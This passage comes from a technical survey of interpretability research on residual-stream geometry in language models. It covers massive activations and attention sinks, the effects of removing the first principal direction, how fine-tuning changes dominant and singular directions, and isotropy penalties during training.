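Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, directly measured the variance along truth directions. For each of nine kinds of statement, they trained a linear probe on the layer 25 activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of true and false statements. The table compares the probe direction's share of the variance with that of the strongest direction at right angles to it.

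| Statements | Truth direction | Strongest direction at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| The same, negated | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two such facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| How many of 2 cities are in a country | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| How many of 5 cities are in a country | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| How many of 6 cities are in each of two countries | 1.1% | 34.8% |
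| Arithmetic with one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Arithmetic with two operations | 0.7% | 36.0% |
| Arithmetic with three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

For negated and joined facts, the truth direction has more variance than any direction at right angles to it. For arithmetic and the longer counting tasks, another direction has roughly 30 to 60 times as much variance as the truth direction. All nine truth directions still have well above average variance, because even 0.5% of the total is far more than the 0.024% that an average direction has in a 4,096-dimensional space.

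The variance share is only a rough guide to how well a probe works. In one-step arithmetic, the direction holds 1.0% of the variance, and true and false statements separate clearly. The share is slightly larger for counting over five cities, at 1.1%, but the probe's AUROC is only 0.82. Accuracy depends on the distance between true and false statements relative to the spread within each group, while the total variance along the direction combines that distance and spread.

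The shares also depend on the texts in each dataset. Statements about which country a city is in are nearly identical apart from the names, so truth can account for much of the variation among them. Arithmetic statements also differ in their numbers and operations. Ordinary text varies in many more ways, so the same truth direction would probably account for a much smaller share there.

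## Removing principal directions while a language model runs

Probes and cosine comparisons use vectors that the model has already computed. If researchers remove a direction halfway through the network, every later layer computes its updates from the altered vector. The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same direction. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose from 13 to 100, but classifiers trained on that layer's vectors were as accurate without PC1 as with it.

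### Massive activations and attention sinks

PC1 is so strong in these models because of a few tokens with massive activations, usually including the first token of the text. Such tokens tend to be attention sinks, which means that many attention heads attend to them although they carry little information. An attention head is one of several units in each layer that copy information between tokens. For each token, the head gives a score s to that token and every earlier one, then turns the scores into weights:

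weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something. When no token is relevant, it can put nearly all the weight on a sink that adds almost nothing to its output.

Suppose the first token has an attention score of 8 and 99 ordinary tokens each have a score of 0. The first token then gets 97% of the attention weight (2,981/3,080, since exp(8) is about 2,981). If an intervention lowers its score to 0, it gets only 1%, and the head mixes in information from 99 irrelevant tokens. Removing whatever marks a token as the attention sink can therefore do great damage, even if the mark is identical in every text.

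*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that massive activations vary much less between inputs than other activations do. In tests on LLaMA2-7B and 13B, the researchers set these activations to zero or to their average values where they first appear. They concluded that massive activations act as fixed but important biases, meaning constants that the model adds regardless of the text.

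In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations to one layer in each model, where the normalization step and the feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) create them together. The residual stream carries them to later layers, where the affected token's vector hardly changes. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the residual stream carries most of these values forward, but traced them to the first layer's feed-forward block.

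A few extreme tokens are enough to dominate the variance. If a fraction p of the tokens lies at a distance M from the rest along some direction, the gap gives that direction a variance of

p(1 − p)M²

For example, if the ordinary tokens have a total variance of 1 across all directions and 1% of tokens lie 50 units away, the gap adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 2,500 = 24.75 to the variance, about 96% of the new total. PC1 then points from the ordinary tokens towards the outliers, and a token's component along it depends mostly on whether the token is an outlier. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan examined, PC1's share of the variance ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

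Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations or just happen to develop them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters that had a separate, protected channel for their answer. The models rebuilt the same kind of first-token outlier inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier larger. This suggests that the outlier has a function.

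Results from image models support the same conclusion. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for 96% of the variance among DINOv2's image patch vectors. It accounted for 4% in a version trained with registers, which are four extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. Their measurement excluded the registers, so the large values may have moved into them.

Although these values serve a function, their usual form isn't necessarily ideal. Shi and colleagues improved results on instruction following and maths by making the massive token's vector less rigid, which selectively weakened the attention sinks.

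### How the choice of tokens changes PC1

If PC1 mostly separates outlier tokens from ordinary ones, leaving out the outliers should sharply reduce its share of the variance. Delisle and Tan recomputed the principal directions for different sets of tokens, and the table gives PC1's share of the variance in percent. Some models normally add a special start token to every text, and two rows show the results without it.

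| Model | All tokens | First position left out | Special tokens also left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start token added | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

Dropping the first position is enough for GPT-2 and for Llama with its start token. It makes almost no difference for Qwen, so Qwen must have outliers at other positions too. The number of unusually long vectors is consistent with this. These vectors make up 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2, or roughly one per text, since the texts average about 76 tokens. They make up 1.9% in Qwen and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B, or about two per text.

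PC1's share of the variance also falls as texts get longer, because a longer text has the same one or two outliers among more ordinary tokens. Delisle and Tan joined texts into sequences of different lengths and found that PC1's share in Pythia-160M was 88% with 128 tokens per sequence, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. The ratio of PC1's variance to all the rest fell from 7.1 to 2.0 to 0.5, close to the fourfold drop at each step that the formula above predicts.

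Studies that take one vector per text, usually from the last token, analyse a different first principal direction (PC1) from studies that pool all tokens. For Llama, deleting PC1 removes the mark of the attention sink if the study pooled all tokens, and some difference between texts if it took one vector per text.

### Deleting PC1 from a middle layer

Delisle and Tan ran eight language models on Wikipedia articles and changed one component of every token's vector at a middle layer, such as layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the basic version, they set the PC1 component to its average over all tokens. A gentler version used the average for each token's position in the text, so the first token kept its usual large value. For comparison, they also set the component along PC2 or a random direction to its average. The table gives the cross-entropy in nats.

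| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unedited | PC1 at its mean | PC1 at its mean for the position | PC2 at its mean | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 | 4.219 | 3.938 |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 3.975 | 4.198 | 4.054 | 3.997 | 3.986 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 3.149 | 3.694 | 3.292 | 3.174 | 3.162 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 | 3.046 | 2.969 |
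| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 2.747 | 2.599 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 2.575 | 2.585 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 3.004 | 3.188 | 3.007 | 2.981 | 3.005 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 2.759 | 3.089 | 2.761 | 2.665 | 2.759 |

Removing a random direction raises the loss by at most 0.013 nats, while removing PC1 raises it by between 0.18 and 5.87 nats. The largest increase is in Qwen, whose perplexity rises from 13 to about 4,600. The random directions don't match PC1 in variance, so the comparison can't separate the effect of removing PC1 in particular from the effect of moving some vectors a very long way.

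The position averages depend only on a token's position, so they contain nothing about the particular text. Llama predicts as well with them as with the true values, and GPT-2 and both Gemma models come within 0.004 nats. The later layers of these four models evidently depend on the PC1 component having its usual value at each position, but not measurably on how it varies from text to text.

The repair is incomplete in the other models, undoing 68% of the damage in Qwen and only 26% in Pythia-6.9B. Qwen's result is probably due to its outliers away from the first position. If they occur at different positions in different texts, averaging by position gives every token an intermediate value, which is wrong for outliers and other tokens alike. PC1 could also hold some text-specific information in these models, and this experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

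PC1's share of the variance is a poor guide to how much removing it worsens prediction. The share is almost the same in Pythia-6.9B and Llama, but removing PC1 raises the loss by 0.41 nats in Pythia-6.9B and 2.01 in Llama. In GPT-2, PC2 accounts for at most about 3% of the variance, yet removing it raises the loss more than a third as much as removing PC1 does. In the Gemma models, removing PC2 slightly improves prediction, for no obvious reason.

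Delisle and Tan also deleted the PC1 direction from the output of one early feed-forward block, where the large values originate, and let the rest of the network run normally. Doing this at layer 1 of Llama (counting from 0) raised the cross-entropy to 10.91, and doing it at layer 3 of Qwen raised it to 10.11. Removing a random direction from the same blocks had almost no effect, and the same was true of removing PC1 from the output of Llama's layer 10. These results support Shi and colleagues' account, in which a single layer creates the massive activations.

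Putting the original PC1 component back at the middle layer did not lower either model's cross-entropy, which stayed at 10.82 in Llama and rose slightly to 10.38 in Qwen. The layers between the deletion and the restoration had presumably already attended to the wrong tokens and written the results into other directions. A large loss after a deletion can therefore come from errors throughout the vector, so it is weak evidence about what the deleted direction contained.

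In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, deleting PC1 from either of the two early blocks that contribute most to it changed the cross-entropy by less than 0.02 nats. This may be because several parts of the network write to PC1, so no single block is essential.

### Classifiers do as well without PC1

To test what PC1 contains, Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on vectors from the same middle layers. The four tasks were to predict the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of product reviews, the topic of news stories and the emotion in short messages. Each text's vector was the average over its first 64 tokens. The table shows the average accuracy in percent for five of the eight models tested.

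| Model | Full vector | PC1 removed | PC1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.02 | 80.04 | 38.19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 85.98 | 85.97 | 39.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.41 | 86.40 | 38.38 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.20 | 86.27 | 38.72 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.40 | 86.57 | 39.75 |

Random guessing would score about 35% on these tasks, and always choosing the most common class would score a little higher, so PC1 alone is almost useless for them. Redundancy can't explain the results in the middle column, because PC1 contained almost no task information to duplicate.

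A model can thus need a direction for its computation even when that direction holds almost none of the information that a task requires. If Delisle and Tan had measured only the cross-entropy, Llama's jump from 2.6 to 4.6 nats would have looked like strong evidence that PC1 stores much of the model's information about the text. The classifiers show that sentiment and topic are still readable at that layer without PC1, but they don't test Llama itself, which would probably do these tasks badly if it ran without the direction.

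The researchers also tried to predict several other quantities from the PC1 component with linear regression. The component explained between 17% and 26% of the variance in the logarithm of a token's position. A component that only marked the first token would explain roughly as much, about 18% in a text of 76 tokens.

In Llama, PC1 also explained 32% of the variance in how surprising the next token was. This may be for the same reason, since the word after a start token is almost impossible to guess.

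PC1 explained at most 1.4% of the variance in word frequency, while the other directions together explained at least 92%. This seems to conflict with the studies of BERT and word vectors that linked the top directions to frequency, but the size of the PC1 component in Pythia-1.4B still has a rank correlation of about 0.54 with frequency. A rank correlation can detect a weaker trend among the ordinary tokens that a straight-line fit hides because a few enormous outliers dominate it.

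PC1 also poorly predicted how strongly an ordinary token attends to the first token in the next layer. It explained under 2% of the variance in seven of the eight models and 13% in Gemma-2-9B. The rest of the vector explained 74% to 94% in every model except Qwen, where it explained 21%. PC1 seems to mark the token that receives the attention, while other directions determine how strongly the remaining tokens attend to it.

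### Keeping only the strongest directions

When Salfati kept only the strongest directions in blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2, perplexity stayed far above normal even with 256 directions instead of eight.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

The strongest directions are clearly not enough on their own. Perplexity is three times as high without the weakest 512, which together hold only about 0.1% of the variance. That is an increase of about 1.1 nats in cross-entropy, compared with 0.8 nats when Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from GPT-2. The comparison is rough because Salfati altered six blocks, while Delisle and Tan altered one layer.

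Salfati concludes that high-variance directions are not the computationally important ones, but the top eight could be insufficient on their own and still be important. Testing the conclusion would require deleting those eight and keeping the other 760. Delisle and Tan's result for PC1 suggests that this deletion would also degrade GPT-2's performance.

The variance percentages in the table also make the loss look more surprising than it is. Most of GPT-2's variance is the gap between the first token and the others, which has little to do with the words in the text. Delisle and Tan found that the 64 principal directions after PC1 leave 54% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Keeping "99% of the variance" can therefore discard about half of the variation among ordinary tokens.

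The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that rebuilds a model's vectors from a small number of learned directions. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B that reproduced 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. When they handled PC1 separately and trained only on the rest, inserting the rebuilt vectors into the model did 44% less damage.

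Salfati's explanation for the keep-only result is flawed. He concluded that importance (variance times sensitivity) must be spread broadly because GPT-2 is roughly equally sensitive to all 768 directions. But if sensitivity is equal everywhere, each direction's share of the importance equals its share of the variance. Eight directions would then hold about 95% of the importance, and keeping only those eight should have preserved most of the model's performance.

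One way to resolve this is to exclude the first token. PC1 accounts for only 4% of the variance among the remaining tokens, so equal sensitivity would imply that importance is widely spread. The sensitivity measurement may also not apply to changes this large, because it used noise with a standard deviation of only 1% of each vector's length.

Salfati used canonical correlation analysis to find the directions in block 15 of Mistral 7B that best predict the last block's output. The top 128 overlapped by only 4% with the top 128 principal directions. Two random sets of 128 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3% on the usual measure, so choosing directions by variance was hardly better than choosing them at random. This supports the claim that variance and predictive value are unrelated, but it doesn't show that high-variance directions are worse than average at predicting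 the output.

### The angle between the main axes and the predicted word

The strongest directions might still matter if they pointed towards the word the model is about to predict. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) measured this in ten instruction-tuned models: Llama 8B and 70B, Gemma 9B and 27B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, Qwen 14B and 72B, and GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. Guda defined the prediction direction as the unembedding matrix's row for the most likely next token, and took the principal directions from the last token of each prompt, so first-token outliers did not affect them.

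| Prompts | Angle at the final layer | Average angle over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| 224 short-answer questions | 73° | 84° |
| 96 story openings | 82° | 87° |
| 84 mixed prompts, including code, maths and several languages | 81° | 86° |

Nearly right angles are normal in spaces this large, so they are weak evidence for Guda's interpretation that they keep the readout clear of interference from the rest of the computation. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically lie about 89° apart, and a random direction makes an angle of about 87° with the space spanned by a dozen axes. At the final layer, the prediction direction is therefore closer to the main axes than a random direction would typically be. The short-answer questions may give the smallest angle because their answers are words such as "Yes", "No" or "B", and differences between such prompts are partly differences in the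 predicted word.

The angles show that most of the variance between prompts has little direct effect on the score of the winning token. At any layer before the last, that variance could still affect the score indirectly, because later layers can turn a difference in one direction into a difference in another.

### Strong directions and the form of an answer

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, found such an indirect effect in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. They computed principal directions from the last tokens of multiple-choice science questions. They then subtracted the top components at layer 12, where the model's vectors change sharply from one layer to the next, and let the model write its answer from there.

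Without PC1, the model tended to drop its usual opening, such as "Sure! Here is the response", and answer directly. Of the responses, 87% kept their meaning. In wording, 62% had different template phrases, 21% were reworded in other ways, and 17% were identical to the originals. In Liu and colleagues' example, removing the top three directions instead made the model discuss each option in turn before assessing it. Removing ten changed little more. The same deletions at layers 6 and 20 did not affect the final answers.

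They conclude that PC1 at this layer mainly sets the format of the answer, while PC2 and PC3 help condense reasoning into a conclusion. The percentages support the first claim reasonably well. A comparison with removing random directions would strengthen it, since any small disturbance might change an opening phrase more easily than a fact. The claim about PC2 and PC3 is much less certain because it rests mainly on reading examples.

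Guda's interventions suggest that this link between strong directions and the kind of answer exists in more than one model. He first set aside the prediction direction, then ranked the remaining directions by how much they varied between prompts. While the ten models continued 80 story openings, he applied a fixed random rotation within a group of these directions at every step, about 70% of the way through the network. Rotation scrambles the information in the group but, unlike deletion, preserves the overall size of the group's component.

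| Directions rotated | Outputs that differ from the first token | Average token at which outputs diverge | Outputs of a different kind | Incoherent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 strongest | 64.0% | 1.17 | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| Next 16 | 28.2% | 5.63 | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Next 33 to 51 | 23.1% | 6.52 | 6.5% | 9.0% |

Rotating 12 random directions made the model do something other than continue the story, such as give writing advice or analyse the prompt's grammar, in only 1.5% of cases. The 12 strongest directions are at right angles to the prediction direction by construction, yet scrambling them usually changed the next token. A direction can therefore be at right angles to the prediction direction in a late layer and still affect the output.

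Intervening at an early layer can also make a direction look less important than it is, because the change may mostly disappear by the later layers. When Guda rotated the strongest directions once, at an early layer, the component along them turned by more than 100°. By the second-to-last layer, it was within 2° of its original orientation in the seven models without a mixture-of-experts design (one that sends each token through only some of the network's parts). Guda describes this as repair by later layers, but their updates may simply have outweighed the altered part.

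The model depends on the weaker directions as a group. At an early layer, Guda scrambled everything outside the prediction direction and the two strongest groups, which was more than 99% of the dimensions. This shifted the predicted probabilities by 2.8 nats on average (Kullback–Leibler divergence), compared with 0.05 for rotating the strongest group alone. Halving the magnitude of the weaker directions without scrambling them also shifted the probabilities by only 0.05 nats.

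Guda then picked out the directions within the remainder that vary most from one token to the next while a model writes, rather than from one prompt to another. Rotating 64 of these (10 in Mistral 7B) made 92.3% of the outputs incoherent. The number of directions can't account for much of this, because rotating 33 to 51 of the directions that vary between prompts caused incoherence in only 9.0% of cases.

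## How fine-tuning changes the dominant directions

If fine-tuning concentrates task knowledge in the dominant directions, as Rajaee and Pilehvar concluded, its effects should appear mainly along those directions. Researchers can check this by comparing a model's vectors or weights before and after fine-tuning. They can also add a training penalty that spreads the embeddings more evenly across directions or concentrates them in fewer, then see whether the model learns the task better or worse.

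### The main direction of change

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 1,152 numbers per vector, on one task each. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving school maths problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The tool-calling copy had 50 training examples and the others had 2,000 each.

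Chopra then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same held-out texts, subtracted one set of residual-stream vectors from the other, and centred the differences. The principal directions of these differences are those along which the effect of fine-tuning varies most from token to token. To interpret them, Chopra used the learned directions (features) of a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, which come with short descriptions. A language model sorted the features most similar to the principal directions into seven groups, including one for trivia unrelated to any assistant skill.

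| Task | Top direction's share of the change, layer 7 | Same, layer 22 | Unrelated features, layer 7 | Same, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 78.7% | 32.6% | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Tool calling | 74.8% | 17.7% | 4 of 10 | 6 of 11 |
| GSM8K | 68.0% | 17.2% | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| WildJailbreak | 89.3% | 20.3% | 4 of 20 | 5 of 10 |

Unrelated features are the largest group for every task at layer 22, but only for GSM8K at layer 7. At layer 7, they tie with formatting features for MultiNLI and tool calling, and reasoning features outnumber them for WildJailbreak. These layer 7 results contradict Chopra's conclusion that unrelated features are the largest group for every task at both layers. Formatting is also relevant to tool calling, because the model has to write its calls in a structured format.

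These results don't settle whether fine-tuning stores task information in the dominant directions. The main direction of the change may not be a dominant direction of the embeddings, and Chopra doesn't compare the two. Centring also removes anything that fine-tuning added equally to every token, such as a constant shift towards step-by-step answers. The change is least concentrated at layer 22, the layer closest to the output, where one might expect the answer to be most developed.

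A few tokens with massive activations could also produce the high shares at layer 7. Suppose one token in a hundred has a value of 2,000 in some direction and fine-tuning raises it by 2%, or 40. If the changes in the other tokens have a total variance of 4, the change of 40 adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 40² = 15.8 to the variance, or 80% of the new total. Repeating the analysis without the first token of each text would test this explanation.

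After fine-tuning, the vectors' average cosine similarity to the originals was at least 0.96 at all three layers Chopra measured, but a strong shared component can hide large changes in the rest of the vector. If 90% of a vector's squared length lies along one direction that fine-tuning doesn't change, an overall similarity of 0.96 can occur even when similarity in the other directions is 0.6. The sparse autoencoder's features changed much more, with a similarity of 0.557 at layer 22 for MultiNLI.

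Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts three times as many features at layer 7 as at layer 22. However, the analysis counts ten features for each direction it flags as unusual, so the ratio reflects three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, not the total number of features that changed.

### Large changes are not always important

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the parts of a model that change most during fine-tuning are the ones a task depends on. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The study examined attention heads and feed-forward blocks, not principal directions.

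They measured change by comparing each layer's attention patterns before and after fine-tuning. They measured the importance of one component's contribution to another by estimating how much the output would change if that contribution came from a corrupted input, such as a review with its sentiment words masked. The estimate multiplies the change in the activation by the output's sensitivity to that activation. Similarly, a direction's importance to a readout depends on both its variance and the readout's sensitivity to it.

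The important components were concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers that changed most were often not the most important ones. Li and colleagues describe the relationship between importance and change as weak, based mainly on a layer-by-layer comparison. To check the importance scores, they corrupted the 400 highest-scoring connections, which lowered performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random connections.

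Changing the important components during fine-tuning can still affect performance on other tasks. In an experiment on two of the models, the researchers identified components that mattered for two different tasks and froze them while fine-tuning on one. Performance on the other task was 2–84% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

The same could be true of directions, although this study doesn't test them. The parts of the embeddings that changed most are therefore not necessarily where the model stores task information.

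### Fewer dimensions after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change how many directions share the variance. A common measure of this is the participation ratio, calculated from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

The ratio equals d if all d directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. Eigenvalues of 100, 4 and 1 give a ratio of 1.1, so the cloud is nearly one-dimensional by this measure.

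*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies what determines whether fine-tuning reuses pre-trained features or learns new ones. In its theory, which is based on a simplified linear network, the outcome depends partly on how large the early layers' initial weights are relative to the later layers'. The theory also implies that no choice of initial weights gives both the strongest reuse of pre-trained features and the strongest preference for solutions that use few features.

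They tested the theory on ResNet-18, an image classifier, by pre-training it on 98 of the 100 classes in a dataset and fine-tuning it on the other two. Smaller initial weights in the early layers generally improved accuracy on new images after fine-tuning. In these networks, the participation ratio of the last layer fell during fine-tuning, and nearly all the remaining dimensions overlapped with dimensions of the pre-trained network.

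This suggests that fine-tuning can keep and strengthen a subset of existing directions, much as some outlier dimensions in language models persist through fine-tuning. But the evidence for transformer embeddings is indirect. Separating two classes takes only one direction, so some loss of dimensions is unsurprising.

The result also seems to conflict with Rajaee and Pilehvar's claim that fine-tuning increases the number of elongated directions, because adding elongated directions can raise the participation ratio. For example, a cloud with one direction of variance 100 and 50 of variance 1 has a participation ratio of 2.2. If nine of the weak directions also grow to variance 100, the ratio rises to 10.8. Both findings could still be right, since they come from very different networks and tasks.

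### Directions in weights and directions in embeddings

Other researchers look for the effect of fine-tuning in the model's weight matrices. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the layer's input, the columns of U are directions in its output, and the singular values in Σ show how strongly W amplifies each input direction. The leading singular vectors are those with the largest singular values. They describe what the layer would do to any input, whereas principal directions describe the vectors that occur when the model reads text.

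If the inputs to W have covariance C, its outputs have covariance WCWᵀ. The principal directions of the outputs match W's left singular vectors, the columns of U, if the inputs have equal variance in every direction, but generally not otherwise. Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. If the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 100, the outputs have variances of 9 and 100. The first axis is W's leading singular direction, but PC1 of the outputs is the second axis.

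PC1 can therefore change while W stays the same, because W receives different inputs from earlier layers. The residual stream also sums the outputs of many layers, so small changes in many matrices can produce a large change in the embeddings.

A few directions also tend to dominate weight matrices much less than they dominate embeddings. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* that about 60% of a matrix's singular directions are needed to account for 90% of the sum of its squared singular values. In the middle layers of many language models, PC1 alone accounts for 90% of the embeddings' variance.

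### Does fine-tuning rotate the leading singular vectors?

Two papers reach opposite conclusions about how fine-tuning changes the dominant directions. In *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of LLaMA3-8B on a set of commonsense questions. In the layers they sampled, fine-tuning turned the leading singular vectors nearly at right angles to the originals but barely moved the weaker ones. It also increased the largest singular values and left the rest almost unchanged. They conclude that fine-tuning puts new knowledge into a few reoriented leading directions.

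Yu and colleagues compared 18 pre-trained language models, mostly encoders such as BERT and DeBERTa, with versions fine-tuned on MNLI (also called MultiNLI). They also examined 14 image models. Here the leading singular vectors changed less than the weaker ones.

The small changes in the leading vectors seem to matter little. In BERT-base, restoring the original singular vectors while keeping the fine-tuned singular values barely affected performance, whereas replacing the vectors with random ones caused a substantial drop. Even swapping the top 30 singular vectors between models fine-tuned on different tasks usually did little harm.

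The size of the weight changes is a more likely cause of the disagreement than the amount of training data, since MNLI has 393,000 training examples and the commonsense set about 170,000. Yu and colleagues found that the leading vectors stay in place mainly when the update is small compared with the original matrix. When the update was large, the vectors stayed put only if the update pointed in much the same directions as the original weights. Si and colleagues don't give the learning rate or number of passes for their full fine-tuning run, so it may have changed the weights much more.

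In another test, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on randomly shuffled labels. Its singular vectors rotated much further than with the correct labels. Fine-tuning can evidently rotate these vectors substantially, and it may usually not do so partly because the pre-trained directions already suit the new task.

The way both papers match the vectors may also contribute. They compare the first singular vector before fine-tuning with the first one afterwards, the second with the second, and so on. In this made-up example, fine-tuning strengthens one direction and rotates none of them:

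| Direction | Singular value before | Rank before | Singular value after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Comparing vectors of the same rank gives similarities of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The leading vectors appear to have turned by 90 degrees, the weak one appears stable, and the largest singular value has grown. This is the pattern Si and colleagues report. Reordering can make stable directions look rotated but can't easily do the reverse, so matching by rank casts more doubt on the 2025 result than on the 2026 one.

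The 2026 paper also doesn't test a large decoder language model like LLaMA3-8B, so both results could be correct for the models tested. Comparing the whole space spanned by the top 30 vectors, instead of one vector at a time, would show whether LLaMA3-8B's leading directions really moved.

Both papers also tried training only selected parts of the weights. Yu and colleagues froze all the singular vectors of DeBERTa-v3-base and trained only how the top 300 combine in the last two layers. This averaged 86.7 on GLUE, compared with 88.3 for full fine-tuning. But training middle or weak singular directions instead of the leading ones made only a modest difference.

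Si and colleagues added a rescaling step to LoRA, a method that trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The average GLUE score was 89.5 with the step aimed at the top singular directions, 89.1 with it aimed at the bottom ones, and 88.1 without it. The practical version of the top-direction method rescales one corner of the weight matrix rather than its singular directions, so we can learn little about those directions from the comparison. Neither paper gives strong evidence that a model has to learn a task through its top singular directions.

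### Training with a penalty on isotropy

When a penalty applies throughout training, the model can move information to wherever the imposed geometry allows. Such an experiment can therefore test whether elongation is useful for learning a task, but it can't show where a model trained without the penalty stores its information.

In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff argue that earlier research drew the wrong conclusions about isotropy because it relied on average cosine similarity and the partition score I(W), which respond to more than the cloud's shape. They build on IsoScore instead. Its published definition takes several steps, but they simplify to

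IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (d − 1)

where PR is the participation ratio. In one of their test clouds, 768 directions have variances of 10, 6, 4, 4 and then 1 for all the rest. The participation ratio is about 666, so the score is 0.87.

IsoScore underestimates isotropy when it is computed from few points, which is a problem during training because each batch contains few texts. With 700 points from a perfectly isotropic 768-dimensional cloud, the score would be about 0.48 instead of 1. Rudman and Eickhoff's version, IsoScore\*, corrects for this by mixing the batch's covariance matrix with one computed from 250,000 token vectors, which they update after each pass through the data. Without this correction, performance fell by as much as 6%.

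Their method, I-STAR, adds the score to the ordinary training loss:

loss = task loss + λ(1 − IsoScore\*)

Here λ is a number the researchers choose, not an eigenvalue. A positive λ rewards isotropy and a negative λ rewards elongation. The score covers token vectors from all layers together, so fine-tuning can change it by adjusting any of the layers. Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned ALBERT, BERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, with five runs per setting. The table shows the gain in points from the best negative λ over ordinary fine-tuning.

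| Task | ALBERT | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 0.00 | +0.25 | +0.06 |
| SST-5 (the same, five levels) | +0.79 | +0.64 | +0.65 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | +1.13 | +0.02 | −1.15 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | +1.22 | +0.29 | +1.23 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | +0.88 | +0.25 | +0.49 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | −0.01 | −0.08 | +0.10 |
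| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | +0.66 | +0.38 | −0.13 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | −0.16 | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | +0.01 | +0.74 | +0.46 |

Encouraging elongation helped in 21 of 27 cases, but the average gain was about 0.35 points. Some gains were smaller than the variation between runs. For example, BERT gained 0.29 points on RTE, where the standard deviation was 0.70 with the penalty and 0.48 without it. I-STAR also had more settings to tune than ordinary fine-tuning, which may explain part of the gain.

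The trend across values of λ is better evidence. Performance tended to fall as isotropy increased, most clearly on SQuAD, RTE and STS-B. The relationship was weak for ALBERT on MRPC and CoLA.

Rudman and Eickhoff also tested CosReg, an older penalty on average cosine similarity that was supposed to increase isotropy. It mainly moved the mean of the vectors towards the origin. After training with CosReg on SST-2, the last layers of the three models had IsoScore\* values of only 0.004 to 0.007. In a 768-dimensional space, these values are equivalent to spreading the variance evenly over about four to six directions.

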